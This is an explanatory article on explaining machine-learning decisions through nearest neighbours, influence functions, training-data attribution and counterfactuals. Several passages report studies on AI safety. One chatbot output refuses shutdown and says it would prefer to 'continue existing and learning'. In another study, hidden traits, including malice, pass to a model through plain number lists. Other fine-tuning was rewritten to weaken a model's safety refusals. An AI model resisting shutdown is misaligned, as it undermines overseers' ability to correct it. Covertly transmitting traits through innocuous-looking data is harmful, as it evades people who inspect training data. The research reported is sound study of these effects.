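The entries in the last column stand for large groups of training examples. On the toxic-speech task, the tree has at most eight leaves for 6,980 training statements, so an average leaf holds at least 872. The clusters average 3,490 statements on that task and about 183,000 sentence pairs on the other. Su and colleagues say L-means reduces the training set to "2-3 examples", but these are cluster centres, which are averages and not actual texts. The accuracy figures also don't show that, with one of the language models, the tree's recall (the share of toxic statements it caught) fell by almost 12%.

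Five neighbours are few enough to read, and they are the complete basis for the k-NN decision. But as Su and colleagues make clear, they explain the k-NN classifier, not the network underneath it, and the two can disagree.

### Where the similarity comes from

Many researchers would say that all of this looks for the explanation in the wrong place. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2013 that deep learning works because networks discover useful representations of the data. Training uses the labels to move cases with the same label close together, so we should expect a new case's neighbours to share its predicted label. Saying that the nearest cases defaulted then only repeats that the network placed the applicant among the defaulters, and leaves unexplained why it did so.

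In the network with one learned feature, the applicant's value is −2, and the three nearest loans are A at −2, B at −5 and E at 2. Two of them defaulted, so a vote also leads to a refusal. But A earned two thousand euros more than the applicant and owed one thousand more, and nobody could tell from the vote why the network treats them as identical. It does so because, in its formula, each extra euro of debt cancels two of income. Someone who saw only the neighbours would have to guess this formula, which explains the decision without them.

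Domingos disputes the premise that gradient descent invents features. He argues that it selects them from the gradients of the network's output, a supply that the network's design fixes in advance. Even so, the selection depends on the path that the weights take, which depends on the training data and their labels, so the kernel is itself a product of training. An exception is the idealised network with infinitely wide layers that Arthur Jacot and colleagues analysed in 2018, whose kernel stays the same throughout training. Its measure of similarity would be independent of the labels, like Euclidean distance in the loan file.

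Card and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to explain why their classifier gives a training example the weight it does. Goodman's complaint about similarity applies even more strongly here, because in a network nobody has specified the respect in which two cases are similar.

Neighbours can nevertheless give clues to it. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model they had trained to compare sentences. One sentence described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the model wrongly classified the statement that his feet weren't touching the ground as contradicting it. The nearest training examples were about boxers, a woman with a bottle and a woman with dogs, but they all mentioned colours and all had the label "contradiction". A separate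 method that estimates each word's effect confirmed that the colour words had influenced the answer. "Mentions of colours suggest a contradiction" is a general statement about features, of the kind Dowek asks for, though it explains a mistake. Somebody still had to infer it by noticing what the neighbours had in common.

### Right neighbours for irrelevant reasons

Such a cue is harder to notice when the answer is right. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small changes in its handler's expression and posture, according to the 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*.

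In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for the effect in embeddings that networks learn without labels for any specific task. They used BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity of two pictures among pairs of features, one from each picture, to show which parts make their embeddings similar. The final version appeared in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

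One test used 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health and 535 chest X-rays, some with COVID-19 and some without, from a public collection. A classifier built on the embeddings of PubMedCLIP, a network for medical images, reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two labels. It was right about every scan from the institutes but labeled 40% of the COVID-free scans in the public collection as positive. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because of text printed on both images, which probably explains the errors. A doctor shown the nearest cases would have seen other COVID-19 patients and might well have found them convincing.

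Everyday photographs gave similar results. CLIP, a general network that matches pictures with text, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every truck picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For pictures of fish, CLIP and two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people in the photographs and hardly at all to the fish. SimCLR and BarlowTwins did use the truck itself in the truck pictures, so the training method matters as well as the data. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute to which several of the researchers belong, warns that such a flaw can spread to every specialised model built on the same embedding.

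Detectors without learned features can have the same problem. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested a detector of factory defects that measures how far a picture's pixels are from those of its neighbours among pictures of faultless products. It missed 4% of defects at first and 26% after a change to smoother image resizing, even though the change improved the pictures. The detector had been relying partly on fine-grained noise in the background. Performance dropped more when the detector added up the sizes of the pixel differences instead of their squares, and less when it added up their fourth powers. A simple distance formula can therefore also find neighbours for irrelevant reasons, although those reasons are easier to work out than with learned features.

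### Does the network follow its neighbours?

*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) measured how often an ordinary network gives a picture the same label as its single nearest neighbour. At the first layer, the two agreed on 96.2% of handwritten digits but only 32.8% of small colour photographs. At the last layer, closest to the output, agreement rose to 99.8% for digits and 88.1% for photographs, as one would expect if the neighbours mostly reflect the network's score.

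For each of 500 test pictures, they also removed its nearest neighbours from the training data and retrained the network from scratch. At most 1% of the digits got a different label. Among the photographs, 21.2% of labels changed after the removal of one neighbour and 19.5% after the removal of twenty. If the neighbours were responsible for the labels, removing twenty should change more labels than removing one. Retraining can also change some labels by chance, and Yadav and Chaudhuri report no comparison run with nothing removed, so removing the neighbours may have caused few of these changes.

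The evidence is better for groups of examples. Rajani and colleagues took a training set of 1,666 sentence pairs and removed the 10% that turned up most often as neighbours. BERT's performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. Training examples that are often neighbours seem to matter more than others to the network as a whole, even if no single decision depends on its own five or ten nearest neighbours.

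The nearest-neighbour description fits a network with a voting layer exactly, and it predicts the labels of many ordinary networks quite well. The sums in the theorems include every training example, so they are closer to Dowek's average over all the cats and dogs than to a vote by a few neighbours. The loan example was easy to check because anyone with the table of six loans could recalculate the distances from income and debt. A network's distances are harder to check because they come from features learned in training, and explaining a decision would mostly require explaining those features.

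## What happens to a model's output when influential training data are removed?

A bank that uses k-NN can delete a borrower's record and quickly find an applicant's new neighbours. With a neural network, whatever the model learned from borrower B is mixed into its weights, so the bank would have to train a new network without B to find out what B contributed. Testing a million borrowers this way would take a million training runs, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result of retraining without doing it. They have also retrained many models to check these predictions.

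### A formula that stands in for retraining

The best-known method uses influence functions, which the statistician Frank Hampel described in 1974 and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Instead of removing a training example outright, one imagines changing its emphasis in training by a tiny amount, ε. Let L(zᵢ, θ) be the loss on example zᵢ of a model with weights θ. Training on N examples with a little extra emphasis on example z gives

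θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The influence of z on an output f, such as an applicant's score, is the rate at which f changes as ε moves away from zero:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) shows which way z pulls on each weight. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves. Its inverse turns the pull into a movement, which is large where the loss curves gently and small where it curves sharply. ∇f then turns that movement into a change in the output. Removing z lowers its emphasis by 1/N, so the predicted change is −I(z)/N. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that the formula predicts equal and opposite changes for adding and removing an example.

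This is easy to check on the small network that reduces each loan to one feature (income minus twice the debt, minus 12). Its only weight is 1/8, and it gives the applicant a score of −0.25, which means a refusal. Without B, the formula predicts a score of −0.235 and retraining gives −0.233. Without D, the formula predicts −0.259 and retraining gives −0.263. The estimate for D is worse because D has the most extreme feature on file, so removing it also changes the curvature of the loss, which the formula holds fixed.

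The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Large networks usually have many equally good settings of their weights, and engineers often stop training before the weights settle. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the formula to estimate how the finished network's weights would shift to fit z a little better if a penalty kept the weights and the other outputs close to their present values. They warn that this local estimate may miss large reorganisations that happen during training, and they do not test how well it matches real retraining.

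### How many examples would have to go?

Early work on the question used much simpler models. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a given prediction. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, for five tasks, including essay grading and hate speech detection. The features were either word counts or BERT embeddings.

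The algorithm estimates how much removing each training example would change the probability for one text. It then collects examples, starting with the most effective, until the estimated probability crosses the threshold for the other label. A better version updates the model as if those examples were gone, estimates the effects again, and looks for a smaller set among them. Where it found a set, the average size ranged from 134 to 569 examples, depending on the task and the features. The training sets had about 7,000 to 18,000 texts, so these averages are roughly 1% to 4% of the data.

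Removing a single training example was sometimes enough to change the model's output. The model judged a film review to be negative although it praised the film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". It would have judged the review correctly without one negative training review, which called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". In another case, an essay about a brave cyclist would have received an A without one training essay about the mood of a memoir. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student could reasonably object that the memoir essay has nothing to do with their own.

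But for essays in general, the algorithm found a removal set in only 9% to 12% of cases. The one-feature loan network shows how a decision can stay the same whichever examples are removed. Its weight has the same sign as the sum, over all the loans, of feature times target, where the target is 1 for repaid loans and −1 for defaults. All six products are positive, so removing loans can bring the weight closer to zero but never make it negative. The bank therefore refuses the applicant as long as any loan is left, even though every loan except F influences the score.

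Changing the labels of two loans can reverse the bank's decision. If D's label becomes "repaid" and F's becomes "defaulted", the weight turns negative and the bank lends. No other pair has this effect, even though F is the loan least like the applicant. Relabelling a loan subtracts its product from the sum twice, while deleting it subtracts the product only once.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, again used logistic regression and searched for the fewest training labels to change in order to reverse a prediction. Retraining on the changed labels reversed between 39% and 87% of predictions, depending on the dataset and features. This falls short of the claim in their abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always reverse a prediction. For a set of consumer loans, their algorithm proposed labels to change in 61%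 of cases, and the prediction changed in 49%.

They also tested whether such sets can expose a bias. They gave 40% of the borrowers an arbitrary "tag X" and the rest a "tag Y", then falsely marked 90% of the creditworthy borrowers with tag X as defaulters. When the trained model misclassified somebody with tag X, falsified labels made up 60% of the proposed set on average, compared with 23% for people with tag Y. Somebody who noticed this pattern could explain many wrong refusals at once with a single sentence about a feature.

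A small set of training records whose removal reverses a prediction gives people something specific to dispute, even if it doesn't show which features mattered. However, Yang, Jain and Wallace note that several different sets may reverse the same prediction. In the k-NN loan file, deleting any two of the three defaulters gets the applicant the loan. A bank that disclosed only the two defaulters with the most reliable records would hide the record the applicant could best dispute.

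### Shutdowns, facts and slopes

Logistic regression suits influence functions because its loss has a single lowest point. Language models are harder to analyze this way, and much larger. Before 2023, the largest network anyone had applied the method to had 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues applied it to a model with 52 billion, using an approximation of the Hessian that relies partly on treating the network's layers as independent.

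One output they studied was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down, in which it said that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, merely shared words with the answer. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew must leave. Another influential passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. A reader might infer that the answer echoes stories about characters who want to stay alive. This would be a general explanation, but a person has to supply it, just as Rajani and colleagues had to notice the colour words among BERT's neighbours.

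Influence on a model's answers is also spread over many training passages. In a model with 22 billion weights, Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential 1% of passages carried between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. If there were a million passages, someone who read the top 10,000 would still miss 48% to 88% of that influence. Relevance to a human reader is also a poor guide to influence. Passages had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer, so a document that stated the right fact in the opposite order could have almost none.

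Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined whether models depend on their data in the same way when they reason as when they recall facts. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and measured the influence of 5 million documents on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each influence score by the amount of information in the answer.

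By this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual recall. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to others, whereas the models mostly drew on different documents for different factual questions. Among the 500 most influential documents, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7% and 0%.

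For the slope problems, formulas or computer code for calculating a slope did appear among the top 100 documents, for 16 of the 20 problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) works for any two points with different x, so it is the kind of general statement that Dowek wants from an explanation. If a model has learned to apply it, one document with the formula explains more about the model's answers than a thousand documents with solved examples do. Influence scores alone can't establish whether the model has learned this, because they measure how much a document raised the probability of the answer, not how the model calculated it.

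In the larger model that Ruis and colleagues studied, the top documents unexpectedly held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, even though the total was smaller for reasoning. They suggest this may be because models need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they allow that the result could be noise. Their sample was a small part of the training data, so it may have missed rare documents with a strong influence on reasoning. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to some of the reasoning steps, and these had little influence.

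### One set of data, many possible models

A network's weights usually start at random values and its training examples arrive in a random order, so two networks trained on the same loans can disagree about an applicant. This complicates any experiment that removes an example and retrains once, such as Yadav and Chaudhuri's.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts this distribution slightly. Suppose 70% of the networks trained on a bank's full file would refuse an applicant, but only 69% of those trained without example B would. The bank would need nearly 17,000 training runs with B, and as many without, to make this difference twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe experiments that remove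 one example as "not broken, just noisy", in reply to earlier researchers who had concluded that influence functions fail to predict the effect of such removals.

Removing a training point can change how much predictions vary between retrained models, as well as their average. In a small test with one input and one output, removing one point moved the average prediction most. Removing another moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary much more. In a bank's training data, a record like the second point might do little to favour either decision but still determine how much an applicant's result depends on luck.

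However, an applicant is refused by one particular network rather than by an average. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ask how that network would have turned out with different training data. They fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the data alone determine the result. Their method works backwards through the record of training, calculating at each step how slightly more emphasis on an example would have affected the final output. Adding up these effects over all the steps gives the exact influence function for the whole training process, rather than an approximation based on the finished network.

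To test MAGIC, researchers repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted loss with the real one. For a small image classifier the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) of Gemma-2B, a Google language model, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap arises because the earlier methods have a different target, average behaviour. MAGIC's predictions get worse when 20% of the data are removed, because they extrapolate in a straight line from the full dataset.

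This makes it practical to say how a few training examples affected one decision by one network. But analyzing each decision takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the training procedure must respond smoothly to small changes in the data, so it often has to be adjusted. The result also applies only to one combination of training data and random choices made during training. If the bank had trained its network from another random start, the same borrowers in the training data might have influenced the same refusal by different amounts.

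Most attribution methods still aim to predict averages, and checking them requires retraining on many subsets of the data, several times each. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how chance in training makes every method look worse than it is. If λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of data, and R is the number of training runs per subset, then

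measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 3.43 for a standard image task. At that value, even a perfect method would have a measured correlation of only 0.48 if the model were retrained once per subset, and 0.77 if it were retrained five times. For two language tasks, λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so chance matters much less there. By estimating λ and correcting for it, they match the accuracy of the usual five-run tests with a fifth to a half of the retraining. Some of the low scores in earlier work may therefore be due more to the tests than to the methods.

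### Deleting an answer or rewriting it

Predicting the effects of removal well does not by itself provide a way to change a model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four language models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on this behaviour. They then deleted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, doubled their emphasis, or rewrote their answers, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

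Deleting or doubling the influential training examples had weak and erratic effects. Neither reliably worked better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes the behaviour moved in the wrong direction. The model declined to answer more often when the answers in the influential examples were rewritten as non-answers, and less often when they were rewritten as attempts to answer. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

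Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested how well the largest of the four models refused dangerous requests. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on the HarmBench benchmark, where a higher score is safer. Deleting the examples that supposedly helped most lowered the score only to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the influential examples to comply with requests lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random ones. On another benchmark, though, where the unmodified model scored 0.792, rewriting random examples lowered the score to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting influential ones (0.334). Much of the effect can therefore come from the new answers themselves, wherever in the data they appear.

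For explaining a model's behaviour, the failure of deletion to change it matters more than the success of rewriting. If a model behaves much the same without the examples that supposedly shaped its behaviour, it is misleading to call them the reason for it. Other examples may have the same effect, which would be another case of overdetermination. Rewriting the examples doesn't show that they were the reason either, because it adds new information instead of removing the old. Luo and colleagues warn against treating the effect of rewriting as a test of the influence formula. Rewriting shows where new training content has the most effect, which is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show what the original answers contributed.

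### Fifty documents that state one fact

Repetition also makes it harder to find the source of something a model has learned. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on documents containing invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents, so the researchers knew which documents an attribution method should rank highest.

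A method called TRAK found about 90% of the true sources when there was one document per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50 differently worded documents per fact. Another method, EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues also used, found 70% in the first case and 45% in the second. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test questions reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, although the invented functions had unusual names that were easy to search for.

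Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the way these methods score a document. The evidence for a fact sits in a few words, but the methods average over the whole text. They also use the gradient of the standard training loss, which nearly vanishes for words the model already predicts with confidence. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word, then

standard gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

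where the log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p reduces a word's contribution to a hundredth. The words that state a well-learned fact are thus the ones that the score tends to ignore. Using the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods.

A document can be a source of a fact without being necessary for the model to learn it. If 50 documents state the fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, and a low influence score would be correct. A method that ranks all 50 at the top is good at finding sources but may not predict the effect of removing them. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested removal on an older benchmark of factual questions. They removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. When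 they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the log-odds version. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

Removing training data had much clearer effects here than in the experiments on declining to answer. A plausible reason is that a model learns a fact from the limited number of documents that state it, but can learn a habit from many examples that never mention it. If so, pointing to training data better explains where a model got a date than why it refused a particular person.

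### Numbers from a model that loves owls

Even if somebody finds the training data that caused a behaviour, a reader may see nothing in them that explains it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. Lists from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect.

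Harmful traits spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly one in ten ordinary questions. Language models that examined the data could not reliably detect the hidden traits.

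This can happen because gradients link a network's outputs, as they do in ordinary training. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of its output is (3, −1) for a question about owls and (2, 1) for a question about numbers. Training one copy, the teacher, to favor owls changes its weights by (0.3, −0.1), which raises its output for owls by 1 and its output for the number question by 0.5. Another copy, the student, starts from the original weights and is trained to match the teacher's new answer about numbers. With a step size of 0.1, its weights change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1), or (0.1, 0.05), and its output for owls rises by 0.25, even though it was not trained on any question about owls.

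In this example, the student's gain is proportional to the square of the dot product of the two gradients. A square can't be negative, so a small training step may leave the student's preference for owls unchanged but can't reduce it. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for any small enough step, provided the teacher and the student start from the same weights. If they start from different weights, their gradients differ, and the square becomes a product that can be positive or negative. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between models built on different base models.

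An influence function could in principle identify the lists of numbers, because the student model would not have acquired the trait without them. Each list would then have a measurable share in the result, like Dowek's "bit of explanation", but a person who read all 10,000 would find only numbers. A different model trained on the same lists would learn nothing about owls, so the effect depends on the student's initial weights as well as on the lists.

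## Can the reasons behind a nearest-neighbour decision be recovered afterwards?

Someone given a list of influential training examples still has to work out what they have in common. Another approach is to keep the training data fixed and vary the applicant's details. If the bank would refuse this person at any income, with their other details unchanged, the refusal doesn't depend on income, and nobody has to read old loan records to find that out. Barceló and colleagues call this the "feature perspective" and have studied how much computation it takes for k-NN.

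### What holds the label in place

A sufficient reason for a label is a set of the case's feature values that guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual is a changed version of the case that gets a different label, as in the advice to refused applicants.

In a small example from Barceló and colleagues, each case has three yes-or-no features, written as 1 or 0, and the file contains all eight possible cases. The cases 011, 101 and 111 are positive and the other five are negative. With k = 1, the classifier labels 000 negative. Feature 3 alone is a sufficient reason for this label, because no case that ends in 0 is positive. Features 1 and 2 together are also a sufficient reason, because 000 and 001 are both negative. Feature 1 is not enough alone, because 011 is positive, and neither is feature 2, because 101 is positive. One label can therefore have two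 reasons with no feature in common, each of which is correct by itself.

The closest counterfactuals are 011 and 101. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature that a counterfactual changes. Otherwise the counterfactual would match the original case on every feature in the reason and still get a different label.

Barceló and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier on pictures of handwritten 4s and 9s, each made of 784 black or white pixels. Changing 13 pixels in one picture of a 4 makes the classifier label it a 9, and those pixels correspond to key differences between the two digits. Thirteen pixels are much easier to take in than a stored picture that resembles the new one in hundreds of places. But the altered picture only has to be slightly closer to a stored 9 than to any stored 4, so a person might still read it as a 4.

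When k = 3, the closest counterfactual for the loan applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 lies just beyond an income of 31.33 and a debt of 9.67. At that point, A is the nearest case, and B, C and E are equally far away. Slightly further on, C and E are closer than B, so they outvote A and the bank lends. If the applicant could change only one figure, they would need an income above 32 or a debt below 8.33.

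Because no counterfactual is closer, the bank refuses everyone within a distance of 1.37 of the applicant. A counterfactual that is only fairly close doesn't guarantee this. For example, a debt of 7 would also get the applicant the loan, but so would many smaller changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that programs that search for counterfactuals usually rely on rules of thumb, and that a counterfactual found this way need not restrict what the classifier does elsewhere.

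The only sufficient reason for the refusal is the applicant's income and debt together, which just repeats the application. Neither feature is enough alone, because the applicant would get the loan with an income of 33 and the same debt of 10, or with a debt of 8 and the same income of 30.

A sufficient reason must hold for every possible value of the other features, which is part of the difficulty. With Euclidean distance, if one feature becomes very large, the stored cases with the highest values of that feature become the nearest. Whether this applicant's debt counts as a reason therefore depends partly on how the bank would treat hypothetical applicants who are billionaires. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a common criticism that such reasons can be excessively large or uninformative because they must hold without exception.

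### How long a computer needs

How hard these explanations are to find depends on the distance formula and on k. The table summarises Barceló and colleagues' results for three formulas. City-block distance adds up the differences between two cases' features, and Hamming distance counts the yes-or-no features on which the cases differ.

| Task | Euclidean | City-block | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
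| Find the closest counterfactual (any fixed k) | fast | hard | hard |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason, k = 1 | fast | fast | fast |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason, k = 3 or more | fast | hard | hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason, k = 1 | hard | hard | hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason, k = 3 or more | hard | hard | harder still |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. "Hard" means NP-hard or, for the checks, equally hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, even if they are slow to find, like a giant sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Trying every possibility is infeasible, since the number of sets that can be chosen from 784 pixels has 237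 digits.

Barceló and colleagues prove that smallest sufficient reasons are hard to find by using a problem called vertex cover. The problem is like placing guards in a museum whose corridors meet at junctions, where a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. Finding the fewest guards who can watch all the corridors is NP-hard. In the proof, they turn each junction into a feature and each corridor into a stored case with a 1 in the features for its two junctions.

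For three corridors in a triangle, the cases 110, 101 and 011 have one label, and 100, 010 and 001 have the other. The new case 000 is closer to the cases with a single 1, so it gets their label. A sufficient reason for that label must include at least one end of every corridor. If it included neither end of a corridor, that corridor's stored case would match the reason but have the other label. The smallest sufficient reason has two features, just as the triangle needs two guards. A program that always found the smallest reason quickly could therefore solve the museum problem quickly.

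Counterfactuals are easier to find with Euclidean distance because the boundary between two stored cases is straight, like the line where income minus twice the debt equals 12. The area where k-NN gives a particular label is therefore made up of flat-sided pieces, and a computer can quickly find the closest point in each. But the number of pieces can grow rapidly with k. With 1,000 stored cases split evenly between two labels, there are up to 500 pieces to search for k = 1, about 62 million for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5.

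If k can grow, finding the closest counterfactual (the nearest input that would be classified differently) becomes NP-hard, even with Euclidean distance. Stone's guarantee of k-NN's accuracy requires k to grow, so meeting that requirement also makes counterfactuals hard to find.

With city-block distance, the closest counterfactual is hard to find even when k = 1 and the file contains just two cases, one with each label. Each feature is like an item that one might pack in a knapsack. Changing it uses up some distance from the applicant and gains some closeness to the other stored case, and the hard part is choosing the best combination. The difficulty comes entirely from the features, since two cases are hardly a large dataset. (Knapsack problems with numbers of ordinary size are usually manageable in practice.)

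NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and general-purpose solvers often do well on the others. For k = 1, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations on a laptop in under two minutes for data with hundreds of features and about a thousand stored cases. But the full digit dataset they drew on has 60,000 training images, and they did not test larger values of k.

Other classifiers are generally no easier to explain. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that computing such explanations is hard for almost all types of model, with linear formulas among the few exceptions. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people often regard as self-explanatory, according to a proof cited in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

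### A short statement with a long proof

A sufficient reason fixes a few features and lets the rest vary, so it is the kind of general statement Dowek asks for. But Dowek also wants a generic proof, and the computer's proof usually isn't generic.

For k = 1 and Hamming distance, a computer can check a proposed reason by going through the stored cases with the opposite label. For each one, it builds a test case with the applicant's values for the features in the reason and the stored case's values for all the others. The reason holds if every test case gets the applicant's label. To check feature 3 as a reason for labelling 000 negative, the computer turns 011, 101 and 111 into 010, 100 and 110, and finds that all three are labelled negative. With 500,000 stored cases of the opposite label, it would need 500,000 checks. The result would be a proof by computer through many separate cases, like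 that of the four-colour theorem. The applicant would get a short statement that is certainly true, but no insight into why.

That may not matter much to someone who only wants to understand the output, because anyone with access to the classifier can test the statement on made-up applicants.

A reason also has to be short enough to use. An applicant could learn a good deal from a reason that includes three of their twenty features, but a reason that includes 300 of an image's 784 pixels is just a large part of the picture. Finding a reason with no unnecessary features is easier than finding the smallest one. The computer starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, as long as the rest still guarantee the label. In the three-feature example, dropping feature 3 first leaves features 1 and 2, even though feature 3 alone would have been enough.

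### Which way the probability slopes

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, use an older method that explains a label by how its probability would change if each feature changed slightly, without aiming to guarantee anything. They call the resulting list of slopes an explanation vector.

The votes in k-NN have no useful slope. The applicant's neighbours vote 2 to 1 for default, and a tiny raise doesn't change that. Baehrens and colleagues therefore approximate the classifier with a smooth one, in which every stored case votes with a weight that falls with distance along a bell curve. With a standard deviation of two thousand euros, chosen here for illustration, the smooth classifier gives the applicant a 76% chance of default. That chance falls by about 9 percentage points per thousand euros of extra income and rises by about 16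 per thousand euros of extra debt.

Baehrens and colleagues tried the method on 150 irises, using k-NN with k = 4 to distinguish the species *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*. The slopes showed that smaller petals distinguish *setosa* from *versicolor*, while larger petals distinguish *virginica* from it. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have shown only that petals matter.

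The smooth imitation had an error rate of 3% in this test, so its slopes sometimes explain a label that k-NN didn't give. Matching k-NN is probably harder with many features, and Baehrens and colleagues warn that fitting the imitation then needs care. Even exact slopes describe only the effects of small changes, and where the probability is flat they are zero and provide no explanation.

### Rules with room to move

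A sufficient reason fixes features at exact values, but people usually explain decisions with ranges. In the loan file with k = 3, the bank refuses everybody with an income below 32 and a debt of at least 10. For any such applicant, at least two of the defaulters A, B and D are closer than C, and at least two are closer than F. E is therefore the only borrower who repaid that can be closer than the second-nearest defaulter, so at least two of the three nearest neighbours are defaulters.

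This rule has no exceptions, fits on one line and covers many possible applicants. It also shows that the bank would have refused this applicant even at an income of 31.9. Researchers call such an "even if" explanation a semifactual.

In 2018, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed a method that looks for such rules, which they call anchors, for any classifier. The program generates random variations of a case and adds conditions to a rule until almost all the variations that satisfy it get the same label. The user chooses how many exceptions to allow. The program ranks the rules that are reliable enough by how many cases they cover.

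Allowing exceptions can shorten a rule considerably. If applicants were spread evenly over the incomes and debts in the loan file, the condition "debt of at least 10" would correctly predict a refusal for 93% of those it covers. A user who required 90% accuracy could drop income from the explanation, but one who required 95% would need to keep it. One exception to the shorter rule would be an applicant with an income of 33 and a debt of 10, who would get the loan.

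These percentages depend on how the program generates its variations. If income and debt usually rise together among real applicants, changing them independently at random will test the rule on many unrealistic applicants. A rule can therefore pass the test and still fail more often than its percentage implies for the bank's actual customers. Formal versions of sufficient reasons that tolerate exceptions also depend on the choice of probabilities, and they are still hard to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a 2021 result that finding them is at least NP-hard, and probably much harder, for classifiers written as a certain kind of logical formula.

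### Two loans that stand for six

Another way to shorten an explanation is to keep only a few stored cases. The safest way to do this is to delete only cases that never affect any label. Barceló and colleagues mention recent work on "thinning" nearest-neighbour files in this way, which could make a classifier easier to understand as a whole. In the loan file with k = 1, none of the six loans can be deleted, because each one determines the label of some possible applicants near the boundary.

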